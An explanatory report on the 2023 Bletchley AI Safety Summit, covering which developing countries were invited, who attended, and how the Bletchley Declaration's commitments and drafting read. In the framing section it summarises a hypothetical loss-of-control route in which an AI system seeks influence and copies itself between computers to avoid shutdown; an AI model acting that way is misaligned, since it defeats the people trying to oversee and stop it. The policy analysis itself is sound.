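# Developing countries at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit: who was invited, what they signed and what their ministers said

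## The summit, its host's aims and the terms used

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a Second World War codebreaking site north of London. It was the first such meeting, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of AI. Among them were India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and Chile ("the eight states").

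The UK government had planned for around 100 people. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the final number at about 150 over the two days. They were heads of government and ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society organisations. On the first day they split into roundtables. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, met her foreign counterparts separately.

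Outsiders could watch the opening speeches on a livestream, but not the roundtables. The public record of the roundtables consists of short summaries without speakers' names. The UK, as host, published these after discussing them with each roundtable's chair. The Chair's Summary is also the UK's own account, and the other participants did not negotiate it.

### The five objectives

The UK government announced five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023:

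1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models) and of the need to act on them;
2. a continuing process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, such as the evaluation of what models can do and the development of new standards;
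5. a demonstration of how safe development will let people use AI for good around the world.

The first four objectives concern safety. Only the fifth mentions the benefits of AI, and it presents them as a result of safety. None of the five covers how a country without large AI companies might obtain models or computing power, although the same announcement included the hope that "nations and citizens globally" would benefit.

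The UK government published the objectives in the same week that Sunak's two summit representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began formal discussions with other countries. It said the objectives came from an initial consultation with "stakeholders", but did not say who these were. Most of the invited governments therefore probably first saw the agenda when it was already finished, though there may have been informal talks before September that left no public record.

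### The catastrophic-risk framing

The host spoke of "frontier AI safety". In practice, this meant centring the summit on severe harm from the most advanced models, and the label "catastrophic-risk framing" refers to that decision. The UK government's September introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It also warned that the abilities of coming models were very hard to predict. In the UK government's programme of 16 October, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), this unpredictability was a third topic with its own roundtable.

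Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. The host's main example was biological weapons. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper written for the summit and dated 25 October, reported that existing models had some ability to design laboratory experiments and find out why they had failed, and that studies had shown models giving instructions for acquiring biological and chemical materials. Someone with little training who was trying to grow a pathogen could in principle ask a model which step had gone wrong. The paper cautioned that laboratory work remained difficult and that the studies had not compared the model's help with what the same person could have found through a web search. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries, the misuse roundtable concluded that the models of 2023 made such attacks only "slightly easier" for less sophisticated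 actors, but that the danger would grow as models improved.

Unpredictable advances are new abilities that developers did not foresee. Companies train a language model by having it predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. Its error falls in a regular way as they add computing power and data, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Specific skills are harder to predict. Some are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, although researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. The step from one model to the next can be large. In the discussion paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4, released months later, scored around the human median. A company about to train a bigger model could therefore forecast its average performance fairly well, but could not reliably predict which particular skills,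 useful or dangerous, it would have.

Loss of control is the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. The discussion paper described two routes to it. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until the economy depends on it so heavily that taking the decisions back would be very disruptive. In the other, a system acts to increase its own influence, either because someone has instructed it to or because training has left it with goals its developers did not intend. This second route is dangerous only if the system is both disposed to escape control and able to overcome people's efforts to prevent it. For example, an AI agent could copy itself from computer to computer and adapt as it goes, so that shutting down one machine would not stop it. According to the paper, no system could do this in 2023, though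 agents had managed some of the component tasks.

Sunak (2023) described these dangers to the public in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and help criminals with cyber-attacks, fraud and disinformation. In the "most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what some call superintelligence. He quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also told his audience not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He argued that even an unlikely and uncertain danger calls for action if the consequences would be grave enough, especially when many of the technology's own developers are warning of it.

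Donelan described a somewhat wider scope on the morning of 1 November, in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. She named four themes: threats to global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. She said some of the risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". She also mentioned the concentration of unaccountable power in a few hands, and asked whether future generations would think her audience had done enough to secure them access to AI's benefits.

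The host qualified its own framing in the discussion paper, which did not state government policy, gave a whole chapter to societal harms such as bias and job losses, and repeatedly noted that experts disagreed. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts still objected that speculative catastrophes were receiving too much attention compared with harms that AI was already causing. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the summit a substantive contribution to global governance but also found that it had moved long-term risks to the front of the safety debate.

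### What the host left to other forums

The September introduction listed misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider risks that the summit would not focus on. The UK government explained that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy were the best places to deal with them, and that it did not want to duplicate that work. It also wanted a small meeting with a narrow subject.

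It was referring to the processes of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries; the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body for applied AI research; the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights; and the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. The earlier announcement had also mentioned the UN and the G20. Still, a developing country concerned mainly with bias or jobs could reasonably have noticed that the host was sending those subjects largely to bodies where countries like it had few or no seats.

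The summit also excluded most "narrow" AI, which is built for a single task, unless it had dangerous capabilities. Military AI was largely outside its scope too. The UK government's Chair's Summary notes that military use came up as a risk but was not the main subject on either day, and refers to a separate summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in February 2023.

The summit still covered wider risks. One of its four roundtables on risk dealt with the integration of frontier AI into society, and the published description listed election disruption, bias and the worsening of global inequalities. A minister who raised inequality at Bletchley was therefore addressing a topic on the programme, though not the host's first priority.

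### Frontier AI, access and capacity building

The host defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Each new generation of models therefore raises the threshold. In late 2023 the term covered mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

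Few organisations could build such a model. The UK government estimated that the most capable ones cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and expected that to rise to hundreds of millions or even billions. A developer also needs computing power ("compute"), data, training algorithms and skilled people, and a country may lack any of these.

"Access" means the ability to obtain and use AI models, computing power, data and know-how, and it comes in degrees. A hospital in Nairobi might pay to send questions over the internet to a model that an American company runs on its own computers, but the company could then change the terms or cut the connection. If the developer has released the whole model for download, the hospital can keep a copy and adapt it, provided it has suitable hardware and engineers. Training a comparable model from scratch is a much bigger task. In the Chair's Summary,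 the UK government recorded concern for developing countries that "may have limited access to the technology stack required to design and develop AI" but would still feel its effects strongly.

Wide access to AI can itself be a safety hazard. When the UK government first explained the summit's focus, it gave the example of "the proliferation of access to information which could undermine biosecurity". The roundtable on unpredictable advances noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it for download. Openly released models are also among the cheaper ways for a poorer country to obtain advanced AI, so restricting them for safety reasons can worsen poorer countries' lack of access.

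Capacity building means helping a country develop the skills, institutions and equipment it needs to use and govern AI. It overlaps with access, but a regulator may be able to use a powerful model without employing anyone who can test whether it is safe. According to the UK government's summaries of the first day, the roundtable on national policy saw a particular need to build capacity across governments, possibly through shared resources and standards, and wanted education and skills training to narrow the digital divide.

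### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is a set of shared digital systems on which governments and businesses can build many services. India's identity and payment systems are the usual example. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number that the Indian state links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and a villager can use it to prove to a bank who she is. Once she has an account, the Unified Payments Interface lets her pay a shopkeeper from her phone, even if they use different banks. Ministries can pay benefits into the same account, and private companies can build apps on top of the payment system, so new services don't need their own systems for checking identity and transferring money.

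India made digital public infrastructure (DPI) a priority of its 2023 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes Brazil, Indonesia and the United Kingdom. In the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Summary* (2023), adopted in Bengaluru on 19 August, digital ministers described DPI as shared digital systems that should be secure, able to work with one another and give fair access to services "at societal scale". They named digital identity, payments and data sharing as basic forms of it. They also called it an evolving concept that countries could adapt and call by other names, and the framework they attached was voluntary. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, recalled that seven months earlier few people had thought any agreement possible. Business Standard's *G20 ministers reach consensus on definition of digital public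 infra* reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, called the agreement the first global consensus on the subject.

DPI is not AI, and the host's five objectives for Bletchley did not mention it. But the UK already knew the term, having agreed to the G20 description of it less than eleven weeks before the summit.

### "Developing country" and "Global South"

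No international body keeps a single official list of developing countries. The UN Statistics Division's *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database* (2016) said there was no agreed method for telling developed from developing countries. The UN's regional groupings at the time put Singapore, a rich country, among the developing regions and some poorer European countries among the developed ones. The UN has an official list of least developed countries, a much narrower group. Of the eight states, only Rwanda is on it.

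Other organisations define developing countries differently. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declare for themselves whether they are developed or developing, and other members can object if a country claims the advantages of developing status. The WTO's *Developing Members* list has 90 names, including Brazil, Chile, India and Indonesia, but also China and Israel.

The World Bank sorts countries by average income into four groups. It used to call the lower groups "developing", but dropped the label in 2016. One of its economists, Umar Serajuddin, told the World Economic Forum (2016) that grouping Malawi with Malaysia was of little use, since Malaysia had more in common with the United States. The income groups are clearer, but they change every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reported that six economies had moved up in the latest revision, and the Philippines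 was one of them, according to a summary from a Mexican university, UDLAP's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Of the eight states, Chile is the difficult one to classify, because the World Bank classes it as high-income while the WTO lists it as developing.

"Global South" is an even looser term. The World Economic Forum's *What's in a name?* (2023) called the region's definition "squishy" and traced the idea to a 1955 conference in Indonesia, where delegates looked for a course between the opposing powers of the Cold War. The phrase later replaced "Third World", which had come to sound pejorative. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that it had become more or less synonymous with the Group of 77, a coalition that developing countries formed in 1964 to negotiate together at the UN. The group has since grown to 134 members, including all eight states. The Global South includes India, which lies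 entirely north of the equator, and excludes Australia and New Zealand, which lie south of it.

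## Which developing countries were invited and who came

On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, the UK government published a list of the governments that had confirmed they would attend. It did not publish a list of those invited or explain why it chose some developing countries over others. The available information about the selection comes from official remarks on the meeting's size, a few press reports and the two lists of countries that the UK released.

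### How the UK chose its guests

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reserved the 100 or so planned places for countries, companies and experts that had "already done thinking in this area", a phrase the government did not define. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two summit representatives, attributed the limit to the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused discussion. The limit meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", he wrote in a post quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

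Clifford gave a clearer rule for companies, which had to be "building the most powerful models". That rule would have excluded all eight states if applied to countries, since none of them had a company building such models. The UK must have had other reasons for inviting them, probably including geographical spread. The UK government (2023) stressed that the 28 countries came from "across the globe" when it announced the Bletchley Declaration.

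A national AI strategy may have helped a country get invited, but the UK did not require one. Rwanda had adopted an AI policy in April 2023 and Chile in 2021. Nigeria and Kenya had no official strategy at the time, according to *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*, an article on the African technology site Condia. The article also reports that all three African signatories ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI.

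The UK government also said it had "actively considered national security" so that invitees would fit British interests. It was giving a written answer to the UK Parliament after an MP asked, before the summit, whether BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, had been invited. The government did not say whether security concerns had kept any country out. It did invite China, and Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, defended that decision in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* by saying that China was the world's second-largest AI power.

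The limit on numbers also applied to rich countries. UKTN, citing the news site Sifted, reported that by 7 September the UK had invited only six of the EU's 27 members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Those six were also the only EU members on the final list. The UK had therefore chosen its EU guests within days of opening formal talks, though no similar report shows when it chose the developing countries.

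The Philippines had its invitation by 17 October at the latest, which gave it at least two weeks to prepare for the summit. The UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* describes a discussion of AI that the British embassy in Manila held that day with Filipino officials, businesses and academics. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, an undersecretary at the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), thanked the UK for including her country in a "ministerial level discussion". Ambassador Laure Beaufils praised the Philippines as one of the first 50 countries with a national AI strategy.

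### Who was expected, and South Africa's absence

The UK refused to name its guests in advance. Its technology department told reporters that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so early, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023). The press speculated mostly about the leaders of rich countries. Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023), published on 21 October, reported that Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau would stay away and that about 100 people from 28 nations would come. It mentioned none of the eight states.

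Two days later UKTN reported, without giving a source, that the United States, Canada, South Africa, Brazil and India were expected to send representatives. Four of the five appear on both official lists, but South Africa is on neither. The South African news site TechCentral pointed out the country's absence from the Declaration on the day of publication.

No reason for South Africa's absence is on record. South Africa may have declined an invitation or never received one, and UKTN may have been wrong. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that every invited nation was sending a senior representative. If they were right, and nobody withdrew in the last ten days before the summit, the UK had not invited South Africa. This evidence is thin, and the British invitation list would settle the matter. An MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists in November 2023, but the UK government replied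 with a link to the organisations that had attended.

South Africa, Argentina, Mexico and Russia were the only G20 countries absent from Bletchley. Three of Africa's 54 governments attended, none of them from North Africa. Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries there. India was the only country from South Asia, so Pakistan and Bangladesh, two of the world's most populous countries, were absent. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore were the only ones from South-East Asia.

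### Two official lists that do not match

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 27 foreign governments, which makes 28 countries with the UK itself. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also lists 28 countries, plus the European Union, but they are not the same 28. The Declaration includes Chile, which is not on the attendee list, and leaves out New Zealand, which is.

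New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, when its technology minister, Judith Collins, called it "an important international agreement" in the government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The delay was probably due to domestic politics. New Zealand held a general election on 14 October 2023, and its new government did not take office until 27 November. By convention, an outgoing government there avoids new commitments that would bind its successor.

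Whether Chile attended is harder to establish. The UK listed it under the heading "The countries represented were", which implies that Chile had someone at the summit. The UK did not add the name later, because Chile was already on the list of signatories that Computer Weekly reproduced in November 2023. Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also counted the 2023 British summit among the AI summits in which the country had participated, in *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a submission to the UN on military AI.

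Five days after the summit, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed the governments that had attended, including New Zealand but not Chile, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023). The ministry very likely copied the British list, errors included, because it put Saudi Arabia between Kenya and the Netherlands, which is alphabetical only if the country is listed as "Kingdom of Saudi Arabia", as it is in the British list. The Japanese list is therefore not independent evidence that Chile stayed away.

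The attendee list also had gaps. InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunisia and based in London, is not on the list but announced that its chief executive, Karim Beguir, had attended both days. A Chilean delegate was probably present, and Chile could have confirmed too late for publication on 31 October. Neither government's account names the delegate, who could have been a minister or an official from the embassy in London.

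### How many developing countries were there?

Definitions of "developing country" differ, so the table covers the 14 of the Declaration's 28 countries that count as developing on at least one of four lists. The World Bank column shows the income groups published in July 2023, which were in force during the summit. The last column is based on the OECD's list of countries eligible for official development aid.

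| Country | World Bank income group | UN least developed country | Group of 77 | OECD aid recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Upper-middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | High | No | Yes | No |
| China | Upper-middle | No | Disputed | Yes |
| India | Lower-middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Upper-middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | No | Yes | Yes |
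| Philippines | Lower-middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | High | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | High | No | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Upper-middle | No | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Lower-middle | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | High | No | Yes | No |
| **Number counted as developing** | **10 (low or middle income)** | **1** | **11, or 12 with China** | **10** |

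The World Bank and OECD columns contain the same ten countries because the OECD bases its list largely on the World Bank's income figures. Chile dropped off the OECD's aid list in 2018, after several years as a high-income country, but has stayed in the Group of 77. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, all much richer than Chile, are also in the Group of 77 but not on the aid list.

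Türkiye and Ukraine, by contrast, are middle-income countries that can receive aid but do not belong to the Group of 77. Türkiye is also a founding member of the OECD, which compiles the list of countries eligible for aid. The Group of 77 lists China as a member, but the Chinese government says it supports the group without belonging to it, so they issue joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China".

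The eight states are those in the Group of 77 column other than China, Singapore and the two Gulf monarchies. They were eight of the 28 countries that endorsed the Declaration. Rwanda was the only attendee among the 46 countries that the UN then classed as least developed.

### The delegates of the eight states

The UK named governments but not the people they sent. *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (Landi, 2023) noted on the morning the summit opened that their names were still undisclosed. When an MP asked for the names in January 2024, the UK government promised a more detailed list "in due course" and said it was still following data protection procedures. The names below therefore come from other governments and the press.

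| State | Delegate | Office | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | Minister of State for Electronics and IT | Minister below cabinet rank |
| Brazil | No name confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kenya | No name confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nigeria | Bosun Tijani | Minister of Communications and Digital Economy | Cabinet minister |
| Rwanda | Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT and Innovation | Cabinet minister |
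| Indonesia | Nezar Patria | Vice Minister of Communication and Informatics | Deputy minister |
| Philippines | Ivan John Uy (announced beforehand) | Secretary of Information and Communications Technology | Cabinet minister |
| Chile | No name confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence for these names varies in strength. Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (2023) reported during the summit that Tijani was representing Nigeria, and Condia quoted from his speech there. The evidence for Ingabire's presence is a photograph published by Condia. Its caption identifies her beside Tijani and "other tech leaders" but does not name a Kenyan.

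The evidence that Uy attended dates from before the event, when Batapa-Sigue mentioned that he would take part. *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a report on the next summit published on her website, confirmed that the Philippines had been at Bletchley but did not say who went. The delegate may have changed late, though nothing suggests this.

All five named delegates were responsible for communications or digital technology at home. Their ministries dealt with internet access, digital services and the growth of local technology companies. A defence or security ministry might have sent someone with different priorities. The delegates' rank was not unusually low. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported in *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023) that a deputy minister, Georgiy Dubynskiy, represented the country, and Japan's communications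 ministry sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the ministerial meeting.

Most delegations must have been very small. The attendee list has 120 entries, covering governments, companies, international bodies, universities and civil society groups, and about 150 people came. That is an average of little more than one person per entry, even counting the British hosts.

### Guests from outside government

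Developing countries had an even smaller share of the other places. The UK listed 40 companies and related organisations, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 were headquartered in the United States. Alibaba and Tencent came from China. The only other guest in this group from a low- or middle-income country was Rise Networks, a social enterprise in Lagos that works on technology skills and education for young people.

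Four of the 46 entries under academia and civil society came from developing countries. Two were Chinese: the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The third was the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, whose government was absent. The fourth was the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, based in The Gambia. The UK classed it with civil society, but it is an official African Union body, set up under a treaty to promote and protect human rights across the continent.

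The list included no company, university or civil society group from India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, the Philippines or Chile. The UK did invite the UN, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, to which all seven countries belong. Among regional organisations, it listed the Council of Europe and the European Commission, but not the African Union itself or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

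## What the Bletchley Declaration says and what signing it meant

The Bletchley Declaration is about 1,100 words long and has ten paragraphs. The UK government published it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. The only date in the text is 2024, when the governments expected to meet again, and the text mentions no sums of money.

### The ten paragraphs

In a diplomatic text, the verb shows how much a government is promising. A government that "affirms" something states an opinion, and one that "welcomes" something approves of what others do. A government that "resolves" to do something goes further, because it states that it intends to act.

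| Paragraph | Subject | What the governments said | Main verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General principles | AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | Affirm, welcome |
| 2 | Development | AI should benefit everyone, for example in health, education, food security and clean energy | Recognise, affirm |
| 3 | Present harms | Bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content need attention | Welcome, note, affirm |
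| 4 | Frontier risk | The most advanced models could do serious harm through misuse or problems of control | Affirm |
| 5 | Cooperation and national discretion | Governments will cooperate on AI risks, and each may classify risks in its own way | Resolve, recognise, note |
| 6 | Development and access | Suitable policies could help developing countries build capacity | Reaffirm, welcome |
| 7 | Frontier risk | Developers of powerful models have a special responsibility for safety | Affirm, encourage |
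| 8 | Frontier risk and national discretion | Governments will study the risks together and write their own policies | "Will focus on" |
| 9 | Frontier risk | There should be a research network on frontier AI safety | Resolve |
| 10 | Future meetings | A global dialogue will continue, with another meeting in 2024 | Resolve, look forward |

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "resolve" four times. The governments resolved to work together on AI risks in general, intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, support a research network, and keep up a global dialogue while continuing safety research. They did not use the word when discussing development or capacity building.

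The signatories called present harms such as bias and loss of privacy "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. But they looked to "existing fora and other relevant initiatives" for that work, a division of labour the UK, as host, had announced in September. The joint agenda in the declaration's eighth paragraph covers only frontier AI.

The Declaration says even less about access to AI. Its second paragraph lists good uses of AI and mentions the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but does not explain how a country without its own AI companies would obtain the models. The Declaration never mentions computing power, though in the Chair's Summary the UK government recorded that some participants considered access to data and computing power among the most critical needs.

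The seventh paragraph gives companies that develop frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including by testing it. But only governments signed the Declaration, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A smaller group of governments and companies issued a separate statement on testing the next day.

### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

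Bloomberg's Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted other countries to say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. The governments did so in the declaration's fourth paragraph, agreeing that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

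The declaration does not define "catastrophic", say how likely such harm is, or mention human extinction, which Sunak had raised in his speech six days earlier. Its sentence on catastrophic harm also covers quite different dangers. A minister who thought loss of control was science fiction could still accept it, because a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon would also cause catastrophic harm. The same paragraph of the declaration raises the more familiar concern that frontier AI might amplify disinformation.

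The sentence assigns no work to anyone. The governments went on to affirm that understanding the risks was "especially urgent", but they did not say who would do the research, who would pay for it or when it would be finished. They came closest to assigning work in the eighth paragraph, where they planned to identify risks "of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them, but they took on this task collectively and set no deadline.

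### The digital divide and capacity building

The words "developing countries" occur once in the Declaration, in the sixth paragraph. The governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide", the gap in access to digital technology. They reaffirmed that international collaboration "should endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate", and welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies" that "could help" developing countries strengthen AI capacity building and use AI for sustainable growth.

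"Should endeavour" requires only an attempt, and "as appropriate" lets each government decide when to make one. Welcoming a policy means only approving of it if somebody adopts it. The sentence specifies no donor, amount or deadline, so a rich country could spend nothing on AI in developing countries without breaking its commitment. A Rwandan minister could quote the sentence when asking for help, but could not point to a government that had promised to provide it.

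A non-binding text can be more specific than the declaration's sixth paragraph. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political agreement on climate change, developed countries set themselves the goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They reached it late, but developing countries could hold them to a figure and a date. The sixth paragraph provides neither the budgets nor the institutional mandates that, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), determine whether governments can carry out their AI commitments.

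At the summit, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners launched an £80 million programme separate from the Declaration, according to the UK government's Chair's Summary. The programme, AI for Development, was for work with innovators and institutions across Africa, so it did not cover five of the eight states.

### "National circumstances"

The phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" appears twice in the Declaration. In the fifth paragraph, the governments recognised that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, which could include classifying risks according to those circumstances and frameworks. In the eighth, they planned to build "respective risk-based policies" for frontier AI and acknowledged that their approaches might differ on the same basis. The work therefore falls to each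 government, on its own timetable and at its own expense.

This left room for very different laws. Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023, a proposed AI law, divides risky systems into "excessive risk" and "high risk", according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). The bill also requires a risk assessment before a system goes on the market and includes penalties. Brazil could endorse the Declaration and still pass this bill, while Nigeria, which had no official AI strategy at the time, could endorse it without passing any AI law.

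Countries with large AI companies had the same freedom. If someone used an American model to attack a Kenyan bank's computers, Kenya could ask the United States for stricter rules on the developer, but the Declaration would do little to support the request, because the American government could reply that its circumstances and laws were different.

### The "internationally inclusive" research network

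In the ninth paragraph, the governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. This is one of the firmer promises in the Declaration, but "support" could mean anything from funding to a public statement. The governments did not say who would run the network, who could join it, when it would start or who would pay for it.

The signatories might not have needed to create anything new. The network was to encompass "existing and new" collaboration, so a government could count research partnerships it already had. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys went a little further than the text when it wrote, in *Deciphering the Bletchley Declaration and White House Executive Order*, that the countries had agreed to set up an international network of AI researchers.

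The Declaration uses "inclusive" six times without defining it. Under its wording, an inclusive network could give Indonesian and Kenyan scientists an equal say in what it studies or only let them read the results.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test and study AI, later took on some of this work. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) lists nine member countries and the European AI Office. Kenya is the only one of the eight states among them. The Declaration promised inclusion but did not mention this network or set rules on membership. The network's narrow membership therefore broke no promise, and the other seven states had no claim to a place.

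The State of the Science report offered developing countries a more definite role. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the UK proposed it in papers accompanying the draft declaration. The report was to summarise existing research, and each country attending the summit would nominate an expert to its panel. The governments agreed to support the report on 2 November, separately from the Declaration.

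### Legal status

The Declaration is a political statement and does not bind its signatories in international law. It has no provisions on ratification, entry into force, monitoring or withdrawal, and no penalty for a government that ignores it. Charles Russell Speechlys described it as non-binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the declarations of the AI summits as soft law, meaning commitments by states that are not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the only binding international treaty on the subject. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, after the Bletchley summit.

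The published Declaration has no signatures and does not use the word "signed", although press reports usually said that countries had signed it. It lists the "countries represented", and in the version dated 1 November 2023 the UK government put this list under the heading "Agreement". British ministers also described the Declaration as signed. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) refers to countries "endorsing" it, but also quotes Donelan calling it an agreement "signed by attendees". Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, wrote in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had signed it. The choice of word makes no legal difference, since signing a non-binding text would not make it binding.

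Joining was still a political act, and governments evidently care which of these declarations they join, even when the texts have no legal force. New Zealand took a year to join the Bletchley Declaration. China endorsed it but not the declaration of the next summit, in Seoul (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The UK and the United States did not join the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. A British minister, Twycross (2025), later explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the UK had agreed with much of the Paris text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance.

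### Who wrote the text

The UK ran the drafting. Sunak's representatives were Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, and Jonathan Black, who had also been the UK's "sherpa" for the G7 and G20, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*. A sherpa is the official who prepares a summit for a head of government and usually negotiates the final statement.

Milligan and Deutsch saw a draft dated 16 October that the UK had circulated to attendees. Another document gave 25 October as the target date for the final wording, so governments had nine days to comment on that draft, though they may have seen earlier ones. The target may have slipped. The Hindu reported that on 26 October Sunak was still promising to "push hard to agree" on the statement, although he may have meant only the formal agreement at the summit.

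A comparison of the draft phrases that Milligan and Deutsch quoted with the final text shows what changed in the last two weeks:

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
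| "potentially dangerous" frontier capabilities | "potentially harmful" AI systems |
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

"Serious" is, if anything, stronger than "significant", but the other changes made the text milder. They removed the word "dangerous" and replaced the idea of an AI system seeking influence for itself with "alignment", the technical term for whether a system pursues the goals people intend. The UK probably did not make all these changes of its own accord, because its press release of 1 November still described frontier capabilities as "potentially dangerous".

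No developing country among the eight states is known to have changed the wording. Milligan and Deutsch described the wishes of only one delegation, the European Commission, which wanted a process for international collaboration and a text consistent with EU law. Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to seek agreement, according to *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, Computing's summary of a Guardian report. Ritchie and colleagues note that China had particular influence because Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would be far less meaningful.

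The sentence on capacity building reads like something a developing country might have requested, but British officials could equally have written it themselves to attract such countries. Milligan and Deutsch's article quotes no passage on the digital divide from the October draft, so it does not show whether the sentence was already there.

The ministers' discussions at Bletchley almost certainly came too late to affect the declaration's text. The UK announced the agreement on the first day, and Donelan called it a first step "as we begin 2 days of vitally important discussions".

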